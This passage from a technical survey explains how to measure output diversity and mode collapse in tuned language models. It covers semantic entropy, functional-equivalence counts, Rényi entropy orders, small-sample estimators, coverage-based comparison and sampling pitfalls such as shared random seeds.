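| Base | 8 | 100 | 3 | 6.64 | 9.64 |
| Tuned, fewer ideas | 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.97 | 10.97 |
| Tuned, uniform style | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3.32 | 6.32 |

In the second row, the text entropy has risen by 1.32 bits even though six of the eight ideas have disappeared. In the third row, it has fallen by a third even though all eight ideas remain.

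In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) divide a model's distribution in the same way, into one over meanings and one over the texts that express each meaning. They argue that tuning should change how a model responds once it has an idea, but should often leave the distribution over ideas as it was after pretraining.

A lower branching factor could therefore reflect fewer ideas, fewer phrasings or both. One experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that stock phrases contribute. A base model wrote most of each response, but a smaller tuned model supplied a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped after them. Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model would have few choices.

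### Exact short answers

When the answer is a number, a name or an option letter, differences in wording are easy to remove. The tester asks for the bare answer or extracts it from a longer response, standardizes capitalization and punctuation, and counts exact matches. This requires only sampled outputs. If the answer is a single token, the model's probabilities give the distribution without sampling.

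Zhang and colleagues also print GPT-4o's five responses to two other short questions, along with answers from eight of the paper's authors. The entropies below, in bits, are calculated from those lists.

| Request | GPT-4o, whole texts | GPT-4o, extracted answers | Eight people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best car to get in 2023 | 2.32 | 0 | 3 |
| A winner of the Fields Medal | 2.32 | 0.72 | 2.75 |
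| A roll of a 20-sided die | 2.32 | 1.92 | 2.75 |

Entropy cannot exceed 2.32 bits for five answers or 3 bits for eight, so the last column is only a rough reference. Still, comparing whole texts gives the same result for all three questions, while comparing the extracted answers shows that GPT-4o varied its die rolls much more than its cars.

Exact matching treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different, though this may matter little for short factual answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026), a paper on detecting wrong answers, used exact matching on two sets of trivia questions, then repeated the analysis with a classifier that grouped answers by meaning. Grouping by meaning made every agreement-based method worse at spotting errors, by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100, but the differences between methods changed by at most 0.4 points in the full results. However, short answers don't show how varied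 a model's stories or essays are.

### Classes of equivalent meaning

For sentences, one can treat each meaning as an outcome. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced *semantic entropy* to do this, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. The calculation has four steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Both papers mostly used ten.
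2. Group the answers by mutual entailment. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model or a smaller classifier makes this judgement. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, so that $p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} q(y \mid x)$.
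4. Take the Shannon entropy of these group probabilities.

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over the three strings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the two Paris answers, which have a combined probability of 0.9, lowers it to 0.47 bits.

Two outputs count as the same only if each entails the other, because a specific answer can entail a vaguer one. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but the second does not entail the first, so they count as different.

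Farquhar and colleagues also describe a *discrete* version that needs only samples. It replaces each group's summed probability with the group's share of the sample, so if seven of ten answers mean Paris, that group gets 0.7. This version is easier to interpret when measuring collapse, because the version with probabilities usually divides each answer's log probability by its length to stop long answers from dominating, so its group weights are no longer the rates at which the model gives each answer.

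Both papers use semantic entropy to predict wrong answers, on the principle that a model that keeps changing its answer is probably guessing. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random predictions give 0.5. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. Removing differences in wording therefore helps to detect errors, which indirectly supports using semantic entropy to detect collapse, where the warning sign is entropy well below the reference.

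The groups can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the classifier matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If A comes first, B joins it but C doesn't, so the three answers form two groups with an entropy of 0.92 bits. If B comes first, both others join it and the entropy is zero. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this but noticed no problem in practice, because most of their short answers were clearly the same or clearly different.

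Mutual entailment works poorly for long texts, since two essays might agree on nine claims and differ on a tenth. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, therefore split responses from 27 models into 70 million single claims and grouped those claims. The entropy then describes the spread of claims rather than of whole responses, so a model that repeated one essay with twenty distinct claims word for word would still have a claim entropy of $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. Claim entropy is useful for comparing how broadly two models cover a topic, but a high value does not rule out mode collapse.

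### Functionally distinct responses

Entailment is also too strict for creative writing. Two stories with the same plot and different character names do not imply each other, but few readers would want both. Zhang and colleagues instead propose *functional equivalence*, under which two responses count as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other.

Human judgement defines these classes. The authors labelled 1,100 pairs of responses as equivalent or not, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. A program builds the classes by comparing each new response with a random member of every existing class. It puts the response in the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The score is the number of classes among ten responses, so it can be computed from sampled responses alone.

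They tested 20 tuned models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,100 prompts that invite varied answers. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct responses out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average, 1.76. Small models had the highest averages, with 6.74 for Llama 3.2 1B. Within the Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 5.66 at 2 billion parameters to 3.03 at 27 billion. On a smaller set of 100 prompts, the eight authors gave more varied answers than three leading models whose responses were sampled independently. The models roughly matched the authors when each model could see its own earlier answers and had to give a different one.

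The study included no base models, so it shows that the tuned models fall short of people but not what effect tuning had. A count of classes also ignores how often each class occurs. Ten responses that split nine to one and ten that split evenly both score 2, although their entropies are 0.47 bits and 1 bit. Some of the distinct responses may also be poor. On a second score that takes quality into account as well, Llama 3.2 1B fell below GPT-4o.

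### Labelled attributes

The coarsest approach groups responses by chosen features. Springer and colleagues asked models for stories and had a language model give each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including location, genre, main character's name and narrative structure. They computed the entropy of each attribute's labels and averaged the results. The average was substantially lower for tuned models than for base models.

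Measuring entropy separately for each labelled attribute requires only samples and a model to label them, and it shows which attributes have narrowed. If entropy falls for location but not for genre, the stories are converging on a few places. Using two labels for the same thing, such as "coast" and "seaside", can inflate the entropy, and the method doesn't measure anything outside the chosen attributes.

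Averaging the entropies of separate attributes also ignores how the attributes combine. Suppose one model writes only lighthouse mysteries and desert comedies, in equal numbers, while a second model writes those two plus lighthouse comedies and desert mysteries, all four equally often. Location and genre each have an entropy of 1 bit in both models, so the averages are identical, but the entropy of the combinations is 1 bit for the first model and 2 bits for the second.

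### Classes that are too fine or too coarse

Merging classes of outputs never raises a model's entropy. By the chain rule, the entropy over fine classes equals the entropy over coarse classes plus the average entropy within the coarse classes, and that average cannot be negative. However, changing the classes can change which of two models has the higher entropy.

Classes that are too fine can hide collapse by counting differences that don't matter. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One answer gave the year 1998 and two gave the exact date, 1 October 1998. The grouping step put the year and the full date in separate classes, so the model appeared uncertain even though its answers were consistent. In a test for collapse, the same error would make a model with one answer appear to have two.

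Classes that are too coarse can create the appearance of collapse. Suppose a base model chooses evenly among eight story ideas, four set at sea and four on land, and the tuned model chooses evenly among eight ideas all set at sea. The entropy over ideas is 3 bits for both models, but the entropy over settings falls from 1 bit to zero. The tuned model has a narrower range of settings but just as many ideas. Coarse classes can also hide a loss. If all eight of the base model's ideas were set at sea and the tuned model kept only two of them, the entropy over settings would be zero for both models.

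### How often grouping goes wrong

Grouping by entailment is fairly accurate on short factual answers from a model that writes coherently. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 judgements by hand on each of two question sets and found accuracies of about 93% and 95%. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy in an audit of 100 questions with ten responses each. Most of the errors in that audit were wordy refusals that the classifier put in separate groups, although they all meant "I don't know".

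Researchers also need to decide separately how to handle refusals. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) exclude them before computing each answer's share. That suits a study of confidence in answers, but it would hide a model's collapse into refusing.

Grouping is much less accurate on awkward text. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsense and accuracy dropped to 61%. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) built test pairs to expose particular weaknesses. Entailment classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a much longer sentence. General-purpose embeddings had the opposite problem, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to a correct answer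 and a version with the key fact changed.

These errors may not affect base and tuned models equally. Base models tend to write less tidily, so a classifier that too readily counts messy answers as different from one another would overstate the base model's variety, and therefore how much tuning reduces it.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with a person's grouping of GPT-4o-mini's responses to questions with many acceptable answers. Where the person found several meanings, an entailment classifier agreed on 85% of pairs. Where the person found only one meaning, it agreed on 89% and so wrongly separated about 11%. At that rate, a fully collapsed model would appear to have an effective number of about 1.1 at order 2, instead of 1.

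McCabe and colleagues also grouped responses whose embeddings lay within a chosen radius of each other. On the questions with several meanings, agreement with the person fell from 82% at a radius of 0.05 in cosine distance to 66% at 0.15. The embeddings don't indicate which radius is right, so this method needs human labels to set it.

The classifier in *NoveltyBench* has a harder task and makes more mistakes. The main text reports 79% accuracy on the 100 test pairs, while an appendix gives 71%. Errors accumulate because the classifier compares each response several times. If it independently misjudged one pair in five, a model whose ten responses were all equivalent would score about 2.0 on average, and one whose responses were all different would score about 5.5. The published averages run from 1.76 to 6.74, so the real errors must be less uniform than this assumes. Even so, such errors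 tend to shrink the differences between models.

Some researchers use a matrix of graded similarities instead of classes. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also avoids classes, but uses a smooth density over embeddings.

Researchers who group outputs into classes can check how much the result depends on the grouping by repeating the analysis at two or three levels of coarseness. In the examples from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o's five names for a grey filly were Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Their entropy is 1.92 bits if spellings must match exactly, 1.37 bits if spaces are ignored, and zero if all names evoking mist or moonlight count as the same. The eight people in the same examples suggested eight different names, including Oolong, Winter and Greg.

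For stories, the levels might be whole texts, functionally distinct plots and broad settings. Pooling the base and tuned models' responses before grouping them, and hiding which model wrote each one, helps keep the boundaries the same for both. Checking about a hundred pairs from each model by hand shows whether the classifier makes more mistakes on one model's responses. If entropy falls at every level, the choice of classes is unlikely to explain the result. If it falls only for whole texts, the tuned model's wording has probably become less varied while its plots and settings have not.

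## Choosing the order of entropy and estimating it from few samples

After deciding which outputs count as the same answer, a researcher must choose which entropy to use, and the choice can change whether tuning appears to have concentrated the outputs. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.5 and fifty others with probability 0.01 each before tuning, and four answers with probability 0.25 each afterwards.

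| Order | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Effective number before | Effective number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.67 | 2 | 51 | 4 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 3.82 | 2 | 14.1 | 4 |
| 2 (collision entropy) | 1.97 | 2 | 3.92 | 4 |
| infinity (min-entropy) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Measured by entropy of order 0 or 1, the tuned model has lost most of its variety. But its collision entropy (order 2) has risen slightly, and its min-entropy (order infinity) has doubled. These results are consistent because the model has lost its long tail of rare answers but also no longer gives the same answer half the time. The change in entropy switches from a loss to a gain at an order of about 1.97, so a researcher who reported only one order could find either a collapse or a recovery in the same data, depending on the order chosen.

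### What each order measures

Order 0 counts every possible answer equally, however rare, and Shannon entropy weights each one by its probability. Orders 2 and infinity can also be interpreted in terms of repeated draws. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) gives these interpretations for a different problem, estimating how many ordinary samples a set of weighted samples is equivalent to. The effective number at order 2 is the expected number of pairs drawn to find a matching pair. At order infinity, it is the expected number of single draws needed to get the most common answer. In the example, finding a matching pair takes 3.92 pairs on average before tuning and 4 afterwards. Getting the most common answer takes 2 draws on average before tuning, and getting any particular answer takes 4 after tuning.

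It also helps to think about how many responses a user will see. The expected number of different answers in $n$ independent samples is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Collision entropy suits someone who samples the model twice. The two answers differ 74.5% of the time before tuning and 75% afterwards, so this user would notice no change. Lower-order entropies suit a writer who samples it sixteen times for ideas and would get an average of 8.4 different ones before tuning and 4.0 afterwards.

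Feng, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Entropy*, 2026) prefer order 2 for tracking a model's next-token probabilities during reinforcement learning. They argue that squaring the probabilities reduces the influence of noise among thousands of unlikely tokens. The same argument applies to whole responses. Suppose a collapsed model gives one answer 95% of the time and otherwise produces garbled text, spread evenly over 1,000 strings that a classifier treats as different answers. Its effective number is 1.72 at order 1 but only 1.11 at order 2. But order 2 is just as insensitive to rare answers worth having, such as the fifty that disappeared in the first example.

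Entropies of different orders can also move in opposite directions when training makes one outcome slightly more likely and reduces all the others in proportion. Feng and colleagues calculate that collision entropy falls if that outcome's probability is above the collision probability $C$ and rises if it is below. The same calculation for Shannon entropy $H$ gives a threshold of $2^{-H}$, which is never higher than $C$. If the outcome's probability lies between the two thresholds, Shannon entropy therefore falls while collision entropy rises.

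For example, suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.45, a second with 0.15 and forty others with 0.01 each. If tuning raises the second answer to 0.25 and shrinks the rest in proportion, Shannon entropy falls from 3.59 to 3.44 bits because the rare answers lose probability. Collision entropy rises from 2.13 to 2.16 bits because it depends mostly on the two most common answers, whose probabilities are now closer together.

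Some changes move the entropy in the same direction at every order. For example, cutting off the rarest answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest lowers it at every order. When the entropy falls at every order, the choice of order hardly matters. A *Rényi profile*, which lists the entropy at several orders, such as 0, 1, 2 and infinity, shows whether this has happened. Ecologists have long reported such profiles for species.

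### A split between orders in self-trained models

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, measured how a whole profile changes as a model trains on its own output. The model was GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. In each of nine generations, the model continued short extracts from books, and Srivastava trained it on the continuations to produce the next generation.

The experiment varied the temperature used to generate the training text, with five runs at each temperature, each using a different random seed. To measure each model, however, Srivastava always sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, then counted how often each word occurred in roughly 48,000 to 70,000 words of output.

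Over the nine generations, the entropy of the word frequencies fell at every order when the training text was written at temperature 0.70, and rose at every order when it was written at 1.25. The temperature at which entropy switched from falling to rising lay between these two and differed by order.

| Order | Temperature at which loss turns to gain | Change after training at temperature 1 (bits) |
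|---|---|---|
| infinity | 0.927 | +0.93 |
| 2 | 0.962 | +0.94 |
| 1 | 0.997 | +0.08 |
| 0 | 1.035 | −0.81 |

Srivastava fixed the temperatures and the analysis, then repeated the experiment with five new seeds. The orders turned in the same sequence, at 0.906, 0.962, 0.999 and 1.032.

Sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation, the plainest way to sample a model, falls in the range where the orders disagree. In samples cut to 13,000 words, the ninth generation used 24% fewer different words than the original model, yet its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher. The rise came from using very common words such as "the" and "of" less, which is hardly a gain in variety. The share of "the" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%, and the ten most common words together accounted for slightly more than the whole drop in collision probability. When Srivastava deleted the fifty most common words from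 both texts, the ninth generation had lower entropy than the original at all four orders. It was also much worse at predicting a novel that it had not trained on, where its perplexity (the effective number of equally likely next words, so lower is better) was 3.8 times the original model's.

Whether Shannon entropy rose or fell depended on how Srivastava measured it. On the longer texts, it fell by 0.13 bits when measured without truncation and rose by 0.22 bits at top-p 0.9. At 13,000 words it rose either way. Text length also reversed the result at order 0. The ninth generation used more distinct words than the original in samples of 1,000 words or fewer, and the loss of vocabulary appeared only in longer samples.

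The direction in which entropy changes at some well-chosen order might still reveal that a model has got worse. Srivastava compared truncated with untruncated training in ten settings, covering several models and five languages. Truncated training always gave lower entropy than untruncated training, at all nine orders tested. A stricter test of direction required every truncated run to move one way from its starting point and every untruncated run to move the other. Seven settings passed this test at orders 10 and infinity, but only three passed at orders 1 and 2.

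Fine-tuning on human-written books also counts against this idea. It changed the entropies in the same directions as self-training, lowering order-0 entropy by 0.64 bits and raising min-entropy by 0.43 bits, but perplexity improved to 0.60 times its starting value. Srivastava concludes that the sign of the entropy change does not reliably identify worse likelihood at any order, and recommends reporting the entropy profile alongside a separate measure of quality.

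These results come from self-training and from word frequencies, so they do not show how preference tuning changes a model's answers. The turning temperatures have no direct counterpart in preference tuning, because a prompt need not have a dominant answer in the way that English text has dominant words such as "the". In either setting, though, low-order and high-order entropies can move in opposite directions when a model loses rare outcomes and uses its common ones more evenly.

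### Why small samples understate entropy

So far the probabilities have been known, but in practice a researcher usually has a few dozen responses and must estimate the entropy from their counts. The obvious method, called the *plug-in* estimate, treats each answer's share of the sample as its probability.

Suppose sixteen responses fall into five groups, with counts of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the plug-in Shannon entropy is 1.875 bits. With sixteen responses, the estimate cannot exceed 4 bits.

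The plug-in estimate is also too low on average when it is far below that ceiling. A model that gives two answers equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. Two samples from it match half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving an estimate of 1, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. Larger samples reduce this bias but don't remove it, because they still miss rare answers and equally likely answers still turn up unequally often by chance.

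The *Miller–Madow correction*, which the psychologist George Miller published in 1955, adds an estimate of the missing amount,

$$\frac{m - 1}{2n \ln 2}$$

where $m$ is the number of different answers in the sample and $n$ the number of responses. For the five groups it adds $4/(32 \ln 2)$, or 0.18 bits, and brings the estimate to about 2.06. The correction works well when the sample contains nearly all the answers. When it doesn't, $m$ is itself too small and so is the correction.

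Bias is usually larger for the more varied model, so it does not cancel when the two models are compared. Suppose tuning reduces 64 equally likely answers to 16, and a researcher takes 16 samples from each model.

| | 64 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| True Shannon entropy (bits) | 6 | 4 |
| Average plug-in estimate | 3.78 | 3.21 |
| Average with the Miller–Madow correction | 4.37 | 3.63 |

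The model has lost 2 bits of entropy, but the plug-in estimates differ by only 0.57 bits on average and the corrected ones by about 0.75, so in this example the error makes collapse look milder than it is. Using more prompts doesn't help, because averaging over even a thousand of them removes the random error but leaves the bias.

### Counting matching pairs

Collision probability does not have this problem, provided one uses the right formula. Squaring the shares in the sample of sixteen gives a plug-in estimate of

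$$\frac{8^2 + 4^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2}{16^2} = \frac{86}{256} \approx 0.336$$

This is too high on average, because it includes every response paired with itself, and such a pair always matches. Leaving those out gives

$$\hat C = \frac{\sum_i n_i (n_i - 1)}{n(n - 1)} = \frac{56 + 12 + 2}{240} \approx 0.292$$

where $n_i$ is the count of the $i$-th answer. This is the share of pairs of different responses that give the same answer. Each such pair matches with probability exactly $C$, so the average of $\hat C$ over many samples is exactly $C$, at any sample size from two upwards. In the comparison of 64 answers with 16, the 120 pairs among sixteen responses would include 1.9 matches on average before tuning and 7.5 afterwards. The fourfold difference in collision probability survives intact.

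Shannon entropy is harder to estimate than collision probability because it depends more on rare answers. Suppose half a model's probability is spread over 500 answers with probability 0.001 each. Together they add only 0.0005 to the collision probability, so missing most of them makes little difference to that estimate. But they add almost 5 bits to the Shannon entropy, and a sample of sixteen can contain at most sixteen of them.

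Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible answers, $k$. This is the number that guarantees a fixed accuracy with high probability, even on the hardest distribution for each method. Wang (2026), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation*, filled the remaining gaps for orders that are not whole numbers, and Adibi and Krysta (2026), in *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation*, settled the question for min-entropy.

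| Order | Growth in samples needed | Value at $k = 10{,}000$, constants left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $k^2/\log k$ | 11 million |
| 1 | $k/\log k$ | 1,090 |
| 1.5 | $k/\log k$ | 1,090 |
| 2 | $\sqrt{k}$ | 100 |
| 3 | $k^{2/3}$ | 460 |
| infinity | $k \log k$ | 92,000 |

The last column shows only how the orders compare, because each formula has an unknown constant in front of it. The square root at order 2 is the same as in the birthday problem. With $k$ equally likely answers, $n$ samples contain about $n^2/2$ pairs, each matching with probability $1/k$, so matches start to appear once $n$ is around $\sqrt{k}$.

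Whole-number orders are easier to estimate than the orders around them because they correspond to something one can count. At order 3, this is the share of triples in which all three responses match, but order 1.5 has no such count. The saving in samples also depends on not pairing a response with itself. Acharya and colleagues show that the plug-in estimate at order 2, which includes these self-pairs, needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to $k$ and so loses the saving entirely.

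Min-entropy depends only on the probability of the most common answer. Adibi and Krysta explain that this probability is hard to estimate when many answers are about equally common, because one of them will come up unusually often by chance and look like a favourite. Far fewer samples are enough when the model has a clear favourite. Adibi and Krysta's bound depends on the probability of the most common answer, so a modest sample is enough for a model that gives one answer half the time, however many rare answers it has.

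When a prompt has only a few modes, the differences between orders matter less. The sample size then depends on the precision needed, and halving the error takes about four times as many samples at both order 1 and order 2.

Converting $\hat C$ to an entropy brings back some bias, because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is not unbiased. This bias was negligible in Srivastava's word counts. For a known distribution built from the original model's word frequencies, 13,000 samples gave a plug-in collision entropy 0.013 bits too low. The order-0 entropy estimate was 1.69 bits too low, because the samples contained 31% of the words.

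Small samples can make the entropy estimate infinite. When a model has 64 equally likely answers, 16 responses contain no matches about 13% of the time, which makes $\hat C$ zero. Averaging $\hat C$ over prompts before taking the logarithm is safer, as is reporting the collision probability itself.

Averaging collision probabilities across prompts and then converting the average to entropy gives a different result from averaging the prompts' entropies. If one prompt has a collision probability of 1 and another has 0.01, the first method gives 0.99 bits (from an average probability of 0.505), while the second gives 3.32 bits. A comparison between models needs to use the same method for each model.

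Like $\hat C$, mean pairwise distance can be estimated without bias from as few as two samples per prompt, whatever distance one uses, provided no response is paired with itself. Including self-pairs would multiply the expected estimate by $1 - 1/n$, making it about 6% too low for sixteen responses. This favours distance over Shannon entropy when samples are scarce, but not over entropy in general, because $1 - \hat C$ is itself a mean pairwise distance in which any two different answers lie 1 apart. With few samples per prompt, order 2 therefore keeps the statistical convenience of mean pairwise distance without depending on where the answers lie.

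### Comparing models at equal coverage

The number of distinct answers grows with sample size, and so does the plug-in Shannon entropy. A model with 100 responses will therefore tend to look more diverse than an equally diverse model with 50. Ecologists correct for this by *rarefaction*. They repeatedly draw random subsamples from the larger sample, each the size of the smaller one, and average the results.

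Equal sample sizes can still mislead. Wright and colleagues note that a given number of samples may reveal nearly everything a narrow model produces but only part of what a broad one does, so the comparison flatters the narrow model. They therefore cut their samples to equal *coverage*, which is the total probability of the answers that have appeared so far. Coverage sounds impossible to know without seeing the rest of the distribution, but the answers that occur only once give a good clue. If a large share of the responses are one-offs, the next response will probably be new as well. The estimate is

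$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n} \cdot \frac{(n-1) f_1}{(n-1) f_1 + 2 f_2}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of answers that occur exactly once and $f_2$ the number that occur exactly twice.

The sample with counts of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 has $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$, which gives a coverage of 0.88. Suppose it came from a tuned model, and that sixteen responses from the base model contained twelve different answers, with one appearing three times, two appearing twice and nine appearing once. The base model's coverage is then 0.45. At equal sample sizes, the base model appears to have 2.4 times as many answers (12/5). Bringing the tuned model down to a similar coverage requires cutting its sample to about two responses, which contain 1.7 different answers on average, and this raises the ratio to about seven.

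That figure is very rough with so little data. Rarefaction to equal coverage discards most of the narrower model's sample, so it works best when the samples are large. If every response in a sample is different, the estimated coverage is zero and no comparison is possible. The researcher then needs more responses or broader classes.

Adjusting for coverage also made a large difference in Srivastava's experiment, where nine generations of self-training at temperature 1 lowered the order-0 entropy by 0.81 bits at equal text length and by 1.91 bits at equal coverage. The drop was larger at equal coverage because about 15,000 words from the last generation covered the same share of that model's distribution as 69,000 words covered for the original model.

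### Collecting the samples

These formulas assume that the responses are independent samples from one distribution, so each response should come from a new session, without the model's earlier answers in its context. If a chatbot gives five different ideas in one conversation, they may differ because each new idea was generated with the earlier ones in context.

Random seeds can make samples dependent less visibly. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one such problem to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. If a user sets one seed for a batch of requests, vLLM gives every request the same sequence of random numbers. Each response is still a correct sample on its own, so inspecting responses one at a time will not reveal the problem.

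Liu and Han found that when five base models wrote texts under a shared seed, 6% to 9% of the texts began with the same three words as another text in the batch, even though the prompts differed. With a separate seed for each request, at most 0.3% did. If the prompts are also identical, a shared seed produces copies, so even a perfectly varied model would look completely collapsed. Giving each request its own seed prevents this. So does asking vLLM for several responses within a single request, because vLLM then changes the seed for each response.

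Both models should also be sampled at the same temperature and with the same truncation. If each answer is a single token, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. For the earlier model with one answer at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01, this raises the most likely answer to 0.98 and lowers the Shannon entropy from 3.82 bits to 0.25. The tuned model's four equally likely answers stay at 0.25 each, with an entropy of 2 bits. Tuning therefore appears to reduce Shannon entropy at temperature 1 but to increase it eightfold at temperature 0.5.

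These settings also affect the entropy of real models. Before any self-training, a Spanish version of GPT-2 in Srivastava's study had a word-level collision entropy of 6.32 bits at temperature 1 and 11.53 bits at temperature 1.5. The right settings depend on what is being measured. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation shows the distribution that training produced, while sampling at a deployed product's settings shows what its users get.

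Less familiar sampling settings can matter as much. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model, has a default repetition penalty that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text. Before Srivastava trained the model further, the penalty alone raised its collision entropy from 6.57 to 7.62 bits. Nine generations of truncated self-training raised collision entropy by 0.47 bits with the penalty on, but lowered it by 1.18 bits with the penalty off. Researchers should therefore set every sampling option explicitly instead of relying on each model's defaults.

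How many responses to collect depends on the measure. For the average collision probability or mean pairwise distance, a few responses to each of many prompts are enough. Estimating Shannon entropy, or supporting a claim that a particular mode has disappeared, takes many responses per prompt. A mode with probability 0.05 is absent from 44% of samples of sixteen responses. It takes 59 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing that mode at least once, and 299 for a mode with probability 0.01.

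Entropy should be calculated separately for each prompt before the results are combined. If a model has one fixed answer for each of 100 prompts, and all the answers differ, its entropy is zero on every prompt, but pooling the answers first would give 6.64 bits. Srivastava shows the same effect in next-token probabilities. At temperature 0.1, the average collision probability of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct over 200 passages was 0.90, which corresponds to 0.14 bits. Averaging the 200 distributions first gave 5.65 bits, because the model put nearly all the probability on a single token that varied between passages.

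The final step is to compute an interval that shows how far the result might change with other prompts. The researcher calculates the difference between the tuned model and its reference on each prompt, then repeatedly draws a new set of prompts from the original set with replacement and averages the differences each time. The middle 95% of those averages is the interval. Resampling individual responses would be a mistake because it creates repetition that the model never produced. Sixteen draws with replacement from sixteen different responses include only 10.3 different ones on average. An interval over prompts also applies only to the models tested, so a claim about a tuning method requires resampling several training runs as well.

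## Measures that combine entropy with similarity

Grouping outputs into classes treats every pair as either the same or different, even a story about a lighthouse keeper and one about a submarine crew, which a reader might call half alike. Mean pairwise distance accounts for partial similarity, but it can rise while a model loses most of its answers. Several measures accept graded similarities and still return an effective number of outcomes. All of them start from a *kernel*, a function $k$ that scores the similarity of two outputs and equals 1 for identical ones. They use the scores in different ways, and some are mean distance in another form.

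### Leinster and Cobbold's diversity

Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, point out that the usual ecological indices rate six dramatically different species as no more diverse than six species of barnacle. Their alternative uses the probability $p_i$ of each outcome and a similarity $Z_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each pair of outcomes.

1. For each outcome, find its expected similarity to a random sample, $(Zp)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\, p_j$. Leinster and Cobbold call this the outcome's *ordinariness*. It is high if the outcome, or anything like it, is common.
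2. Average the ordinariness over outcomes, using a type of average that depends on the order $\alpha$.
3. Take the reciprocal.

Together the steps give

$$D_\alpha^Z = \left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,\alpha-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

with limits at orders 1 and infinity. If different outcomes have no similarity at all, $(Zp)_i$ is just $p_i$ and the formula gives the ordinary effective number. At order 2 it reduces to one over the mean similarity of two independent samples:

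$$D_2^Z = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')]}$$

The four story settings, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, show the effect. The first and last, the lighthouse and the submarine, have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.

| Order | Effective number, ignoring similarity | Leinster–Cobbold number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 3.36 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 2.25 |
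| infinity | 2 | 1.67 |

Graded similarity reduces the error that results when a classifier splits one answer into two. In an example from Leinster and Cobbold, three unrelated species have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a taxonomist then divides the most common one into two equal species. The effective number at order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if similarity is ignored, but rises only to 1.75 if the two new species have a similarity of 0.9.

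Accounting for similarity can also reverse a comparison. Leinster and Cobbold reanalysed counts of six butterfly species in the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. Ignoring similarity, the effective number at order 2 is 3.68 in the canopy and 3.21 in the understorey. But most of the canopy butterflies belong to a single genus. With a similarity of 0.5 between species of the same genus, the canopy's effective number falls to 2.43 and the understorey's to 2.84. Leinster and Cobbold say that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily. They argue that ignoring similarity is also a choice, and an extreme one, since it treats all species as having nothing in common.

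*GAIT* (Gallego, Vani and colleagues, 2020) brought similarity-sensitive entropy into machine learning. In one of its examples, two of three items are nearly identical. Shannon entropy is highest when each item has a probability of one third, but similarity-sensitive entropy is highest when the distinct item has 0.454 and the near-duplicates have 0.273 each. A model can therefore score higher with a less even distribution over its answers, if the extra probability goes to an answer unlike the others.

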